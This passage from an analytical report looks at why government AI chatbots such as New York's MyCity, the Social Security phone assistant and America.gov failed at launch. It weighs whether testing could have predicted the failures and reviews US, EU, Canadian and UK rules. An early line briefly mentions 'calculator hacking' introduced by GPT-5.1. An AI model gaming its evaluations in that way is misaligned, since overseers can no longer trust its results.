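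| Seen and launched anyway | Testers found the fault and officials went ahead | A test report or a reliable witness | A pass mark that officials had to respect |
| Unknown | The agency published no usable account of its tests | | Publishing the tests |

A failed launch counts against the tests only if testers checked for the fault and missed it, or never checked for it. If officials saw the fault in testing and launched anyway, the tests had predicted the failure.

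OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT include an example of each. The difficult prompts missed changes in extremism, and OpenAI's list of misbehaviours did not yet include calculator hacking when GPT-5.1 introduced that behaviour. Public agencies have said much less about the launches below. One assistant can also have faults in several categories.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in September 2023, according to the NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report* (2025) on MyCity, the city's online portal. Mayor Eric Adams presented it that October. The chatbot used Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence*, 2024). A notice on the site warned that the chatbot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content"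 (Engadget, *NYC’s business chatbot is reportedly doling out ‘dangerously inaccurate’ information*).

The Markup and THE CITY, two non-profit newsrooms, tested the chatbot with questions that a small business owner might ask. They reported on 29 March 2024 that it said employers could take workers' tips, shops could refuse cash and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three are illegal in New York, with rare exceptions for vouchers. The ban on refusing vouchers dates from 2008, as Quartz notes, and the law on cash from 2020.

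The chatbot also contradicted itself. A tenants' lawyer asked it whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if their landlord doesn't make repairs, and it answered "no". Reporters sent the same question twice and got two replies that differed drastically from the one the lawyer received. After the first article, the city added a notice telling people not to use the answers as professional advice. When a reporter then asked "Can I use this bot for professional business advice?", the chatbot said yes.

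Adams kept the chatbot online. He conceded that it was "wrong in some areas", but argued that any new technology has to go into "the real environment" before its makers can fix its problems, according to TechRadar's *Faulty AI that told people to break the law*. His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared it to MapQuest, an online map service that was unreliable at first but improved. Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called the city's approach "reckless and irresponsible" and said the city was releasing unproven software without oversight, according to NYU Tandon's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

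The mayor's argument is weak for these errors. Real use can reveal questions that nobody foresaw, but the reporters found these errors by typing ordinary questions about tips, cash and rent into a public web page. They didn't need access to users' messages, and officials could have typed the same questions before launch. The officials would probably have been testing the same model, because the city did not replace GPT-3.5 until the summer of 2024.

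### What the city had tested

City officials have said little about testing of the chatbot before launch. In October 2024, city council member Erik Bottcher asked Alex Foard of the Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI), which is responsible for the chatbot, what testing was done before launch. Foard said he would have to ask the team, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy* (2024). He did not run the chatbot himself, so his answer isn't evidence that nobody had tested it.

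A month earlier, the city's chief technology officer, Matthew Fraser, had described a check made after the bad publicity. citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024) quotes him as saying that staff looked up every time someone had asked one of the reported questions and found very few errors beyond those already reported. He gave no numbers, so the finding means little. If only ten people had asked about tips, two more wrong answers would be "very few" but also a fifth of the answers.

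More than a year later, auditors for the city's comptroller recommended that OTI try to provoke inaccurate and inconsistent answers. OTI replied that it already did so and gave them a one-page summary of a test from 2023. The auditors found that the summary lacked the detail to show whether the testers had looked for such answers or how often they had tested.

So some testing did take place, but the illegal advice could still belong to any of three categories. Testers may have asked about tips and got a correct answer, since the chatbot's answers varied, or they may never have asked. Or they may have seen such errors, and officials may have decided a warning on the page was enough.

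The Markup reports comments from a March 2024 panel that give conflicting hints about whether testing had revealed the chatbot's errors before launch. Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, mentioned a lawsuit over an Air Canada chatbot's wrong answer about refunds and said, "That can't happen to government." He does not sound as if he knew about the errors in his department's chatbot. Rakesh Malhotra, whose company had worked with the department on that chatbot, said that people should "expect some bumps". Neither remark shows what the testers had found, so the errors at launch belong under "unknown".

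### A disputed accuracy rate

The auditors had better records for 2025, and these led to a dispute about how to count. OTI told them that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate every week and that negative feedback amounted to about 2.25% of responses. The auditors got very different results from the agency's own data:

| Measure | OTI's figure | Auditors' figure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, August 2025 | Over 95% of the prompts it had recorded | 84.8% to 92.7% of the questions users had asked |
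| Negative feedback, July and August 2025 | About 2.25% of all responses | 71% of the users who gave a rating |

Both feedback figures appear to come from the same 50 complaints. Users asked just over 2,200 questions in those two months, and 70 people clicked "thumbs up" or "thumbs down". Fifty is 71% of 70 and about 2.3% of 2,200. OTI's figure counts everyone who didn't click as satisfied, while the auditors' figure covers only people who cared enough to click. If each person rated one answer, the share of unsatisfactory answers could be anywhere from 2% to 99%, so neither figure is a usable estimate.

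The gap between OTI's accuracy figure of over 95% and the auditors' 84.8% is more informative, because at least a tenth of the questions must have been missing from OTI's count. The auditors don't explain what happened to them. If the chatbot failed to answer them, OTI's figure measures accuracy only on answered questions, while the auditors' figure also reflects how often the chatbot answered. OTI also left out responses that its reviewers had marked as having "room for improvement", so its figure doesn't show how many answers fell short without being wrong.

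The audit's examples are mostly refusals and contradictions, not illegal advice like that of 2024. When the auditors asked whether a restaurant could leave its rubbish five feet from the property line, the chatbot said it had no information. When they asked again, it gave a detailed answer. It gave no useful reply to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but answered in detail when they changed the word order. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. The auditors warned that people with learning disabilities or English as a second language might suffer most.

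This pattern fits what reporters saw. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, city staff improved some answers after the 2024 articles but also appeared to limit which questions the chatbot would take. In one weekly report, OTI's reviewers listed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered. It had failed to answer 23 of them, including one about who the mayor was.

OTI's weekly report for August recorded no inconsistent responses, although the auditors found some by repeating their questions. The review method may explain the difference, because reading each logged answer once doesn't show whether the same question would get a different answer if asked again.

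OTI rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations. In its reply, which the NYC Comptroller (2025) printed in full, the agency complained that the auditors relied on "isolated examples without proportional context". The complaint has some merit, because the auditors say their test results can't be projected to all the chatbot's answers. They found contradictions but couldn't establish how often they occurred.

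The contradictions are easier to classify than the illegal advice. In March 2025 OTI extended the chatbot from business rules to city services in general, which was in effect a second launch. Users and reporters had published examples of contradictory answers a year earlier, so the agency had ample opportunity to know about the fault. It belongs under "seen and launched anyway", though officials may have believed that the newer model had fixed it. Foard told the council in 2024 that upgrades had reduced errors, but he could not say by how much.

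In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and cited it as an example of wasteful spending. His spokesperson said that a member of his transition team had read the reporters' articles and proposed cutting it. By 4 February, after more than two years of public use, the city had taken the chatbot down, with a note that its "beta test has ended".

The city still lacked some rules that might prevent a repeat. Smart Cities Dive reported that the state comptroller, in a follow-up to a 2023 audit, found that OTI had not yet developed requirements for approving AI tools or finished its work on monitoring their accuracy and bias.

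### Social Security's phone assistant

In 2025 the US Social Security Administration, which pays benefits to about 74 million people, introduced an AI assistant to answer its phone line. KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* describes a call by John McGing, a former employee of the agency, who wanted to know how to prevent his son from receiving overpayments that the government might later reclaim. Whatever he said, the assistant gave stock answers to general questions, and it did not respond to the keys he pressed. Eventually it malfunctioned and transferred him to a person.

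Marcela Escobar-Alava, the agency's chief information officer under President Biden, said her staff had worked on such an assistant but had not released it. They first wanted to clean up the policy and regulatory information it relied on, so that its answers would be consistent and accurate. She described the new administration's approach as "let's go fast and fix it later". Other former officials, some anonymous, also told KFF Health News that the agency had rushed out technology their administration had considered unready.

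If these witnesses are right, this is a clear case of "seen and launched anyway", and it counts in favour of testing, because the assistant's testers expected the kind of trouble that callers later had. But the witnesses served the previous administration and are criticising its successor. They also gave no error rate or pass mark, so it is hard to tell how far from ready the assistant was.

The agency may also have launched something different from what it had tested. Kathleen Romig, a former official who now works at a left-leaning policy institute, said a former executive had told her that the assistant used a list of common questions with canned answers that weren't adapted to callers' circumstances. Escobar-Alava had heard much the same. If so, the phone line would be closer to older chatbots with prepared replies than to an assistant that composes its own.

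This affects which test could have predicted the failure. Officials can read every canned answer before launch and check that it is true, but they need to forecast how often callers will ask about something else. Suppose the prepared answers are all correct but cover only 60% of what people ring about. The assistant would score 100% on a test that used only questions those answers cover, while 40% of callers would hear an answer to a question they hadn't asked. A sample of earlier calls would have revealed the problem without any AI.

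The agency said in July 2025 that the assistant was handling nearly 41% of calls, but an assistant can handle a call without giving the caller what they need. The agency's spokespeople did not reply to KFF Health News, but the commissioner, Frank Bisignano, defended automation in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren. He wrote that the changes let the agency deal with the vast majority of calls automatically or by calling people back. Warren said he had also agreed to an inspector general's audit of the agency's customer service data. The audit would settle the dispute about the assistant only if it covered the content of the answers as well as waiting times.

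### America.gov's first two days

The White House launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. Oberoi (2026) reports in *The US government now has an AI chatbot* that it draws on more than 29,000 official sources and could only provide information at launch, with forms and applications to follow in 2027. It runs on Gemini, from Google, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company.

On the first day, the assistant contradicted President Trump on several subjects. It said that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election and that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii. When asked about widespread fraud in 2020, it replied that official federal assessments had found none "at a scale that changed the outcome" (The Straits Times, *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*, 2026). The next day, it answered the same question by saying it did not provide political commentary. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's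 new chatbot debunk his lies*, dates the change to within hours of the launch.

The change was partial and temporary. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the assistant refused to tell Lotz who had won the 2020 election when she asked at about 9.15 on the second morning. A colleague in New Jersey also got refusals, but the assistant told another in Arkansas that Biden had won. It was answering Lotz again by the time she published her article that day. It also kept contradicting the president about inflation.

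Officials may have changed the assistant's instructions, but there are also innocent explanations. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that such questions may be close to the model's cutoff for what is too political to answer, so whether it replies is a matter of chance. Gemini and Grok may also handle them differently. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads an organisation that evaluates AI, agreed that it could be chance but said the assistant's guardrails might also be steering answers towards the president's views. The agency that hosts the site did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about the guardrails.

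Nesting's third suggestion was that users were seeing stored replies. America.gov says it may reuse some answers for up to two hours. This could mislead testers as well as users. If a tester asks twenty times in an hour who won in 2020 and gets the same reply each time, the assistant looks consistent, but the tester may have seen one stored answer twenty times. To measure how much the answers vary, testers would have to turn off the storage or spread their questions over several days.

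#### Was it a failure?

Whether the first day's answers were a failure depends on what the assistant was for. Gounder's *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* quotes the White House's promise of "simple answers only from official government sources". By that standard, it was correct to say that Biden won and a fault to refuse, because official records contain the result. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, found that the assistant's early answers were generally consistent with government records.

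The refusals imply a narrower purpose. The assistant told Lotz that it answered only questions about "government services and official information", and that election results were political commentary. If the White House wanted it to help people only with passports and pensions, it was right to refuse, and the first day's answers were true but outside its remit. An agency is entitled to set a narrow remit, but it has to apply it evenly. This remit was not applied evenly, because the assistant declined to discuss the election but still corrected the president on inflation.

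On the same morning, the assistant answered some users and refused others who asked the same question. This is a failure under either standard, because the refusals were wrong if the question was within the assistant's remit and the answers were wrong if it was not.

It is also unclear whether the first day's answers surprised the White House, which said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate and reliable information. If testers had asked about 2020 before launch and marked the reply against official records, they would have passed it. To predict the embarrassment, they would have needed a list of questions on which those records contradict the president. Their marking and their forecast of accuracy could both have been correct, and the people who ordered the launch would still have thought it went badly. For these reasons, America.gov belongs under "unknown".

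#### What the headlines left untested

Most of the assistant's users presumably want help with government services, and questions about elections are a poor test of how well it provides that. Gounder, a physician, tested whether it would follow the evidence on controversial subjects such as autism and vaccines. She asked it 37 health questions and found that it got some right and some wrong. Even if these had been a random sample of health questions, a score of 80% would have a margin of error of 13 percentage points either way. A test of its advice on benefits would need questions about income limits, missing documents and deadlines, and specialists to mark the answers.

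FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* (2026) reported that, soon after the launch, specialists in government technology said the real test was whether the site would make services easier to use, which it did not yet do. Mary Bati, the top technology official at the studio that built the site, said the greatest sign of its success would be the hours it saves Americans at home. The studio could turn that into a forecast by timing people as they look up how to renew a passport with and without the assistant, predicting the time saved, and repeating the timing after launch.

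Any such forecast would soon need updating. Bati said the assistant changes constantly as more agencies connect their services. She expected online passport applications to start in December 2026 and to be open to the vast majority of Americans by the end of 2027. An error in a passport application could do more direct harm than a wrong link.

### Comparing the cases

| Launch | What went wrong | What was known about testing | Category | Main doubt |
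|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyCity, 2023 | Told businesses they could do illegal things | A one-page summary of a test | Unknown | Nobody outside can tell what the testers asked |
| MyCity's extension to all city services, 2025 | Contradicted itself and refused valid questions | Users and reporters had found contradictions in 2024 | Seen and launched anyway | Officials may have thought a newer model had solved the problem |
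| Social Security phone assistant, 2025 | Gave stock answers that did not fit the question | Former officials say they tested it and held it back | Seen and launched anyway | They gave no results, and the agency may have launched a different version |
| America.gov, 2026 | Gave some users an answer and refused others | Its guardrails were not public | Unknown | The White House may have foreseen the answers |

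The Austrian careers chatbot also belongs under "unknown", because the employment service has not made clear whether it looked for stereotypes before launch. The older version of Canada's tax chatbot may be closer to "seen and launched anyway", if the 70% that the tax agency reported to Parliament was a measured accuracy rate.

Users asked the US health department's nutrition chatbot on realfood.gov about things its makers had apparently not planned for. A screenshot of a strange answer doesn't show whether the makers never tried such questions, which would put the fault under "never tested", or tried them and accepted the replies, which would put it under "seen and launched anyway".

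None of these launches is confirmed to have followed careful testing that missed the problem. They are therefore weak evidence that tests can't predict how assistants behave, and somewhat better evidence that agencies don't test enough, don't act on the results or don't publish them.

### Hindsight

Testing is more fairly judged by whether testers who did not know where the faults were could have found them with reasonable effort. Hindsight makes the right questions seem obvious, as a question about tips does once reporters have published a wrong answer to it.

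Suppose a chatbot explains 200 rules to business owners and always gets three of them wrong. If testers pick 50 rules at random and ask about each one once, they have a 58% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer. If the chatbot gets those three rules wrong only half the time, the chance falls to about a third. A reasonably careful team could run this test in good faith, see no errors and launch. The fault would then belong under "tested and not seen".

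But the team could also ask about all 200 rules five times each, which would give it about a 91% chance of seeing at least one error on each of the three faulty rules. At three minutes per answer, experts would need 50 hours to mark the 1,000 answers. The Markup reports that New York spent close to $600,000 on building the foundations of its chatbot, so the city could have afforded this testing. Even allowing for hindsight, it could probably have found the chatbot's errors about well-known laws before launch.

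The same allowance matters less for the Social Security assistant, because the former officials say they held it back before it caused any trouble. But they told reporters about their doubts after callers had begun to complain, and people tend to remember their earlier warnings as clearer than they were. A dated test report would be better evidence than their memories.

### The launches that make the news

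Reporters rarely write about an assistant that explains parking permits correctly, so the cases above can't show how often launches fail. They can't show how well tests predict failure either. Take 100 invented launches:

| Test result | Went well | Went badly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Bad, but the agency launched anyway | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Of the launches with good test results, 86% went well, compared with 33% of those with bad results. If the news covers only the 30 launches that went badly, readers will see that ten of them had passed their tests and may conclude that tests are unreliable. An agency needs both percentages to decide how far to trust its own test, and it can't calculate them without counting the launches that went well. The table also leaves out assistants that agencies held back because of a test, such as the British government's first GOV.UK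 Chat prototype.

News coverage is also a poor guide to which failures do the most harm. MyCity's chatbot received about 35 questions a day in the summer of 2025, while the Social Security assistant was handling two in five calls to a national phone line. Illegal advice and contradictions of a president are easy to explain in a headline. GOV.UK Chat gave a group of tax specialists wrong advice about the tax on giving a house to a sister. That mistake could harm someone far more than a refusal to discuss an election, but few readers would recognise it as an error.

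Some failures are more likely than others to become public. A former official has a motive to tell a reporter about a warning that successors ignored, while staff who forgot to test for something have no such motive and may never realise what they forgot. "Seen and launched anyway" is therefore probably more common among known cases than among all failed launches, and "never tested" is probably less common.

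## Deciding whether a forecast is good enough to launch

Mayor Adams and the critics of New York's MyCity chatbot agreed that it gave wrong answers. They disagreed about whether it should stay online, and a better forecast would not have settled that. The decision to launch depends on how often an assistant will be wrong, how much its mistakes will harm people, and what help they can get without it. An official could reasonably accept 90% accuracy for questions about a library's opening hours, where a wrong answer wastes a journey, but reject it for questions about the deadline for an eviction appeal, where a wrong answer can lead to someone losing their home.

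No single pass mark suits every service. Jasmin Manseau, who teaches management at the University of Ottawa, told the reporter Justin Escoto that government AI needs to reach "70 per cent, 80 per cent, 90 per cent" accuracy. An assistant that is 70 per cent accurate makes three times as many mistakes as one that is 90 per cent accurate.

### "It is more accurate than the call centre"

Canadian auditors got accurate answers to 17% of their questions about individual taxes when they rang the Canada Revenue Agency, while the agency's own tests put its new chatbot at about 90%. It is tempting to conclude that the chatbot should answer the public. That conclusion needs four premises:

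1. The assistant and the staff faced the same questions.
2. Markers judged both by the same standard.
3. A wrong answer does the same damage whoever gives it.
4. People are equally likely to discover the mistake and put it right.

The Canadian figures are not a fair comparison, because the auditors wrote their own questions and the agency has not published the ones it used. A fair test would put the same random sample of real questions to the assistant and the phone line. Even then, people may want different things from each. Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits* describes Wanda, the virtual assistant of a New York food programme for mothers and young children. Nearly half of Wanda's users thought they were starting an application. Comparing answers would not show whether the assistant met that need. The comparison also changes after launch.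 If the assistant takes the easy questions, staff are left with the hard ones, and their measured accuracy falls even though they are no worse at the job.

It is easier to mark both sets of answers in the same way. The same specialists can mark them all without knowing which came from a person. A phone transcript is easy to recognise, so an editor could first reduce every answer to a plain list of claims.

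The damage from a wrong answer depends partly on who else gets it. The Canadian agency had 4,547 contact centre agents in the year to March 2025, and they don't all make the same mistakes. If one agent in ten gives the wrong deadline, a random tenth of callers get it. An assistant with the same error rate might give the wrong deadline to every widow who asks and the right one to everybody else. But engineers can correct an assistant's mistake for all users in a day, while retraining thousands of agents takes much longer.

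Errors are also easier to correct by phone in some ways and on screen in others. An agent may notice that a caller sounds puzzled and check the answer. A caller who rings again may reach someone who knows the rule, whereas the assistant may repeat its mistake if asked again. But the assistant's users have the answer in writing, usually with a link to the official page, and can show it to an adviser. An agency could compare the two channels by planting a few known errors in a supervised test and counting how many participants spot them in each.

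Even if all four premises are true, launching could be the wrong choice, because the call centre might improve. Anatoliy Gruzd, a Canadian researcher on digital technologies, told Escoto that the tax agency should find out why its staff get answers wrong before it launches any major AI project. If staff misread unclear guidance, an assistant that works from the same guidance may misread it too. The agency should therefore compare the assistant with both its current service and the best service it could provide for the same money. Britain's Department for Business and Trade adopted this principle in its framework for public-facing language models. Martina Marjanovic, who describes the framework in Laing and Coyne's *Generative AI in government* (2024), writes that an economic appraisal of the options should come before any decision to use a language model.

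### Callers who never get through

Comparing accuracy also leaves out people who get no answer, and counting them strengthens the case for an assistant. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada reported that the tax agency received more than 32 million calls in a year and that just over 10 million reached an agent. Callers who chose to speak to an agent waited about 31 minutes on average. Some of the other 22 million calls will have been repeat attempts or calls handled by the automated options, but many callers must have given up.

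An invented example shows how much the callers who don't get through matter. Each month 10,000 people ring a benefits office, and 3,000 get through. Agents give 20% of those 3,000 a wrong answer, so 600 people miss a payment or a deadline. Some of the other 7,000 also miss out, while the rest find the answer elsewhere. An assistant would answer all 10,000 and mislead 10% of them, or 1,000 people. For simplicity, everyone who is misled or misses out loses the same amount.

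| Share of unanswered callers who miss out | People harmed with the phone line | People harmed with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 740 | 1,000 |
| 5.7% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 1,300 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 2,700 | 1,000 |

The assistant makes half as many mistakes per answer as the agents, but it does more harm if fewer than 5.7% of the callers who get no answer miss out. This is because it answers far more people, and people usually stop looking after a wrong answer, when they might have kept looking if they had received no answer.

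The share of unanswered callers who miss out affects the result more than the assistant's accuracy does. Raising the accuracy from 88% to 92%, which is about the range of uncertainty left by a 900-question test, changes the assistant's total by 400 people. Raising the share of unanswered callers who miss out from 2% to 30% changes the phone line's total by almost 2,000. An agency could therefore spend months refining its accuracy forecast and still not know whether to launch.

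Staff could estimate the missing number without much difficulty by ringing back a random 300 of the people who hung up, asking what they did next, and having a specialist check whether those people missed anything. If 10% had, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points, so the true share would probably be above 5.7%.

The calculation changes again if the assistant attracts people who would never have rung. Suppose 20,000 people ask the assistant instead of reading the official page, and 10% of them go wrong. If 5% would have misunderstood the page, another 1,000 people miss out, which is more than the 300 whom the assistant saves in the third row of the table. If 15% would have misunderstood it, 1,000 fewer miss out. Comparing the assistant with the call centre can't settle which is the case, because these people would not have called.

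### Learning by launching

Supporters of an early launch argue that only real use fully tests an assistant. Pilots partly support this, since citizens phrase questions in ways that officials don't expect. Supporters also argue that waiting does harm. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the US Office of Personnel Management told federal agencies that failing to use AI in hiring may be harming the efficiency and quality of the process, and that its chief information officer called some agencies "overly cautious". Benefits offices have a more pressing reason to hurry, because stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks are due in 2027 for SNAP and for Medicaid, the health programme for Americans on low incomes. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* reports that states are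 giving some of the extra work to AI.

The effect of delay depends on the same unknown as the rest of the calculation, the share of unanswered callers who miss out. If 30% do, each month without the assistant harms 1,700 more people than a month with it; if only 2% do, it harms 260 fewer. Anyone who says that waiting is harmful is also making a forecast, and should have to produce evidence for it.

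Critics object that citizens bear a risk they haven't agreed to and often don't know about, whereas a volunteer in a drug trial is told the risks and can refuse. Citizens who read that an assistant "may make mistakes" can't tell whether it is wrong once in ten answers or once in 10,000. The agency could show its forecast beside the chat box instead, for example "In our tests, about one tax answer in ten was wrong."

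Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that set home care hours and cut them for thousands of residents, told Axios that states must vet such technology properly or do without it. De Liban found that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be, and that for more than a year and a half nobody on its staff could explain how the algorithm worked. Although the Arkansas system made decisions rather than answering questions as an assistant does, the case shows a weakness in launching a system to learn how it behaves. Without a forecast, officials have no figure they can use to judge whether the results are worse than they should be.

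Corrections also often don't reach the people who need them. If an assistant gives the wrong deadline for three months, engineers can fix it and post a warning, but only people who come back will see it. Users of GOV.UK Chat asked about two questions each in its first seven weeks in the app, so many probably never returned. If users are anonymous, staff can't write to them either. The service could let people leave an email address to receive corrections to their answers.

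The supporters' argument, like Adams's defence of MyCity, doesn't hold for faults that a specialist could find in an afternoon. Even where real use is necessary, that doesn't mean the whole public has to take part.

### Starting in a few places

Amanda Renteria, head of the public-technology non-profit Code for America, recommends trying a programme in small counties before extending it to a whole state. She told Axios that officials should also watch for sharp drops in eligibility, which could mean that an AI system needs correcting. For an assistant that only answers questions, the equivalent warning would be a drop in applications, because people who are wrongly told they don't qualify seldom apply.

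One small county receives too few applications to show whether an assistant is putting people off applying. If it normally receives 200 a month, chance alone will move the figure by about 28 either way. An assistant that put off one applicant in 20 would reduce it by only 10, which officials could not distinguish from chance. Twenty such counties would receive 4,000 applications, with chance variation of about 124, so officials could detect a loss of 200. They should choose the counties at random and compare them with the rest of the state, since applications also rise and fall with the season and the economy. Small counties may have fewer speakers of other languages than cities do, so a state that tests only in small counties will learn little about those users.

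Code for America suggests starting with narrow tasks, and even with prepared replies. Its chatbot for Maryland helped families find out whether they had to apply for a summer food benefit and let them update their address. Officials hardly need to forecast the accuracy of prepared replies, but they also learn little from them about how a language model would handle open questions.

A small trial is most useful when officials are willing to act on a disappointing result. In New York, Code for America and the state's health department added live chat with staff to the Wanda assistant. The staff could not see applicants' records and often had to refer people to local offices. The department decided not to invest in live chat, and instead improved the assistant and the website.

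The British business department's framework goes further than choosing a few places. Marjanovic writes that the department would ideally randomly assign users to the language model or a comparison group, then follow up with both groups after the trial. This would measure the number missing from the calculation above, because the comparison group shows what happens to people without the assistant. It would detect rare failures only if the trial were very large.

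### What the rules require before launch

Most rules on government AI cover systems that help make decisions about people, so an assistant that only gives information usually doesn't have to be tested, even if its answers determine whether people apply.

| Rules | Is an information-only assistant covered? | What must the agency publish? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal memo M-25-21 | Usually not by the duty to test | Summaries of waivers and of decisions that a listed use is not high-impact |
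| EU AI Act | Probably not as high-risk, unless it assesses eligibility | For high-risk systems, a summary of the rights assessment |
| Canada's directive | Not if it directs people to government websites | For covered systems, the completed impact assessment |
| UK transparency standard | Yes | A description of the tool, with no required pass mark |

#### United States

The main federal text is M-25-21, a memo from the White House budget office (Vought, 2025, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*), which agencies still worked under in autumn 2026. It imposes extra duties on agencies that use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Before launching such a system, an agency must test it and assess its impact, including how the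 system compares with existing processes and what would happen without AI. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the system must check the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. An agency that can't inspect a supplier's model must test it in another way, for example by asking it questions and observing the answers.

Officials can argue that an information assistant is not high-impact because no agency decision is based on what it tells people. Alder reports that agencies have often made this argument about tools that don't make decisions themselves. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that a tool can greatly affect an outcome without being subject to the safeguards. The argument gets weaker once an assistant takes applications, as America.gov is due to do, because under the memo, AI is presumed to be high-impact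 if it is a principal basis for agency action on people's ability to apply for critical federal services.

The memo also exempts pilots from its minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and people can opt out where possible. Agencies must still apply the practices to pilots where practicable. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must review the waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary. According to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026), the Department of Homeland Security went further in September 2026 by letting its chief AI officer waive any requirement of the department's own directive, as long as the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy.

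None of this requires agencies to publish their test results. The memo also doesn't bind states or cities, so it never applied to MyCity and doesn't apply to a state's own SNAP assistant.

#### European Union

The EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to evaluate whether a person is eligible for essential benefits. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services*, the high-risk category includes a chatbot that answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular application, but excludes a system that matches people with suitable support services without evaluating their eligibility. The document's examples don't include a chatbot that answers citizens' questions about benefits.

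An assistant that explains the rules on savings is probably outside the high-risk category. One that asks for a person's age and savings and replies "You qualify" is harder to classify, because it evaluates eligibility even though it does not grant the benefit. Asking for missing facts makes answers more accurate but may also bring the assistant under stricter rules. The draft guidelines that the Commission presented on 19 May 2026 will not settle the matter. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that they will remain non-binding even when final, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

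Developers of high-risk systems will have to test them before launch against measures and thresholds set in advance, which most of the agencies described above are not known to have done. Public bodies will also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use such a system, under the European Commission's *Article 27*, and enter a summary in an EU database. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but high-risk systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation limits the 2030 deadline to high-risk systems, although the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) applies it to "any type of AI system" for public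 authorities. Every public chatbot in the EU must already make clear to people that they are dealing with AI.

#### Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make or support administrative decisions. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists a "chatbot that directs a client to government websites" as out of scope. An assistant that composes its own answers does more than this, but it still seems to be outside the directive unless its output is used in a decision about the person. The Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot has a further exemption because the agency's founding law excludes it from the directive.

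The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before a covered system goes into use. The assessment has 65 questions about risk and 41 about ways to reduce it, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The questions cover the system's design, data and likely impact, so a department can answer them without knowing how accurate the system is on any topic. Canada is stricter than the United States about pilots, because the directive applies to them whenever their output contributes to decisions about real clients.

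#### United Kingdom

The British rules apply more directly to assistants that only give information. The government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers tools that interact with the public as well as those that influence decisions, and the science and technology department published its record of GOV.UK Chat under it. The standard is government policy, not a statute, and a department can comply without meeting any accuracy target. The business department's framework for randomised trials is also not law, only that department's policy.

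British equality law may be more demanding. Public authorities must have due regard to equality in everything they do. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken this duty by not checking whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. An agency that launched an assistant without comparing its answers for different groups could face a similar challenge, although the ruling did not concern chatbots.

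### Who pays for wrong advice

In most cases, the citizen bears the consequences of wrong advice. Canada's Taxpayer Bill of Rights promises complete, accurate, clear and timely information. But according to the tax lawyer David Rotfleisch, people who file incorrectly because they followed the tax agency's advice can appeal only the interest and fees.

In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the US Supreme Court similarly held that wrong advice from an official could not entitle someone to money that the law did not allow. Charles Richmond, a retired navy welder with a disability pension, had asked navy staff how much he could earn without losing it. They gave him a rule that Congress had already changed, and he lost six months' pension. An assistant that repeats an outdated page would put its users in much the same position. M-25-21 doesn't help them. It creates no rights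 for the public, and the appeals it calls for are for people affected by AI-enabled decisions, not people who never applied.

Private companies can be worse off than governments when their chatbots give wrong information. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the airline had sold him a ticket, and the ruling doesn't bind courts that hear claims against a tax office.

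Under German social law, the state can bear more of the loss. If someone misses a benefit because an authority breached its duty to advise, the courts can order the authority to treat them as if the advice had been right, for example by accepting a late application. It is less certain whether this extends to an assistant's answers.

An agency could offer similar protection voluntarily by promising to accept late claims from anyone who can show that its assistant misled them. Users would need a dated copy of the conversation, which is easier to provide for a chat than for a phone call. The agency would also have to budget for the errors it forecast. If the office in the example above expected to mislead 1,000 people a month at a cost of £300 each, and a tenth of them claimed, it would need £30,000 a month. An official who had to find that money would have a strong reason to ask how reliable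 the 10% error rate was.
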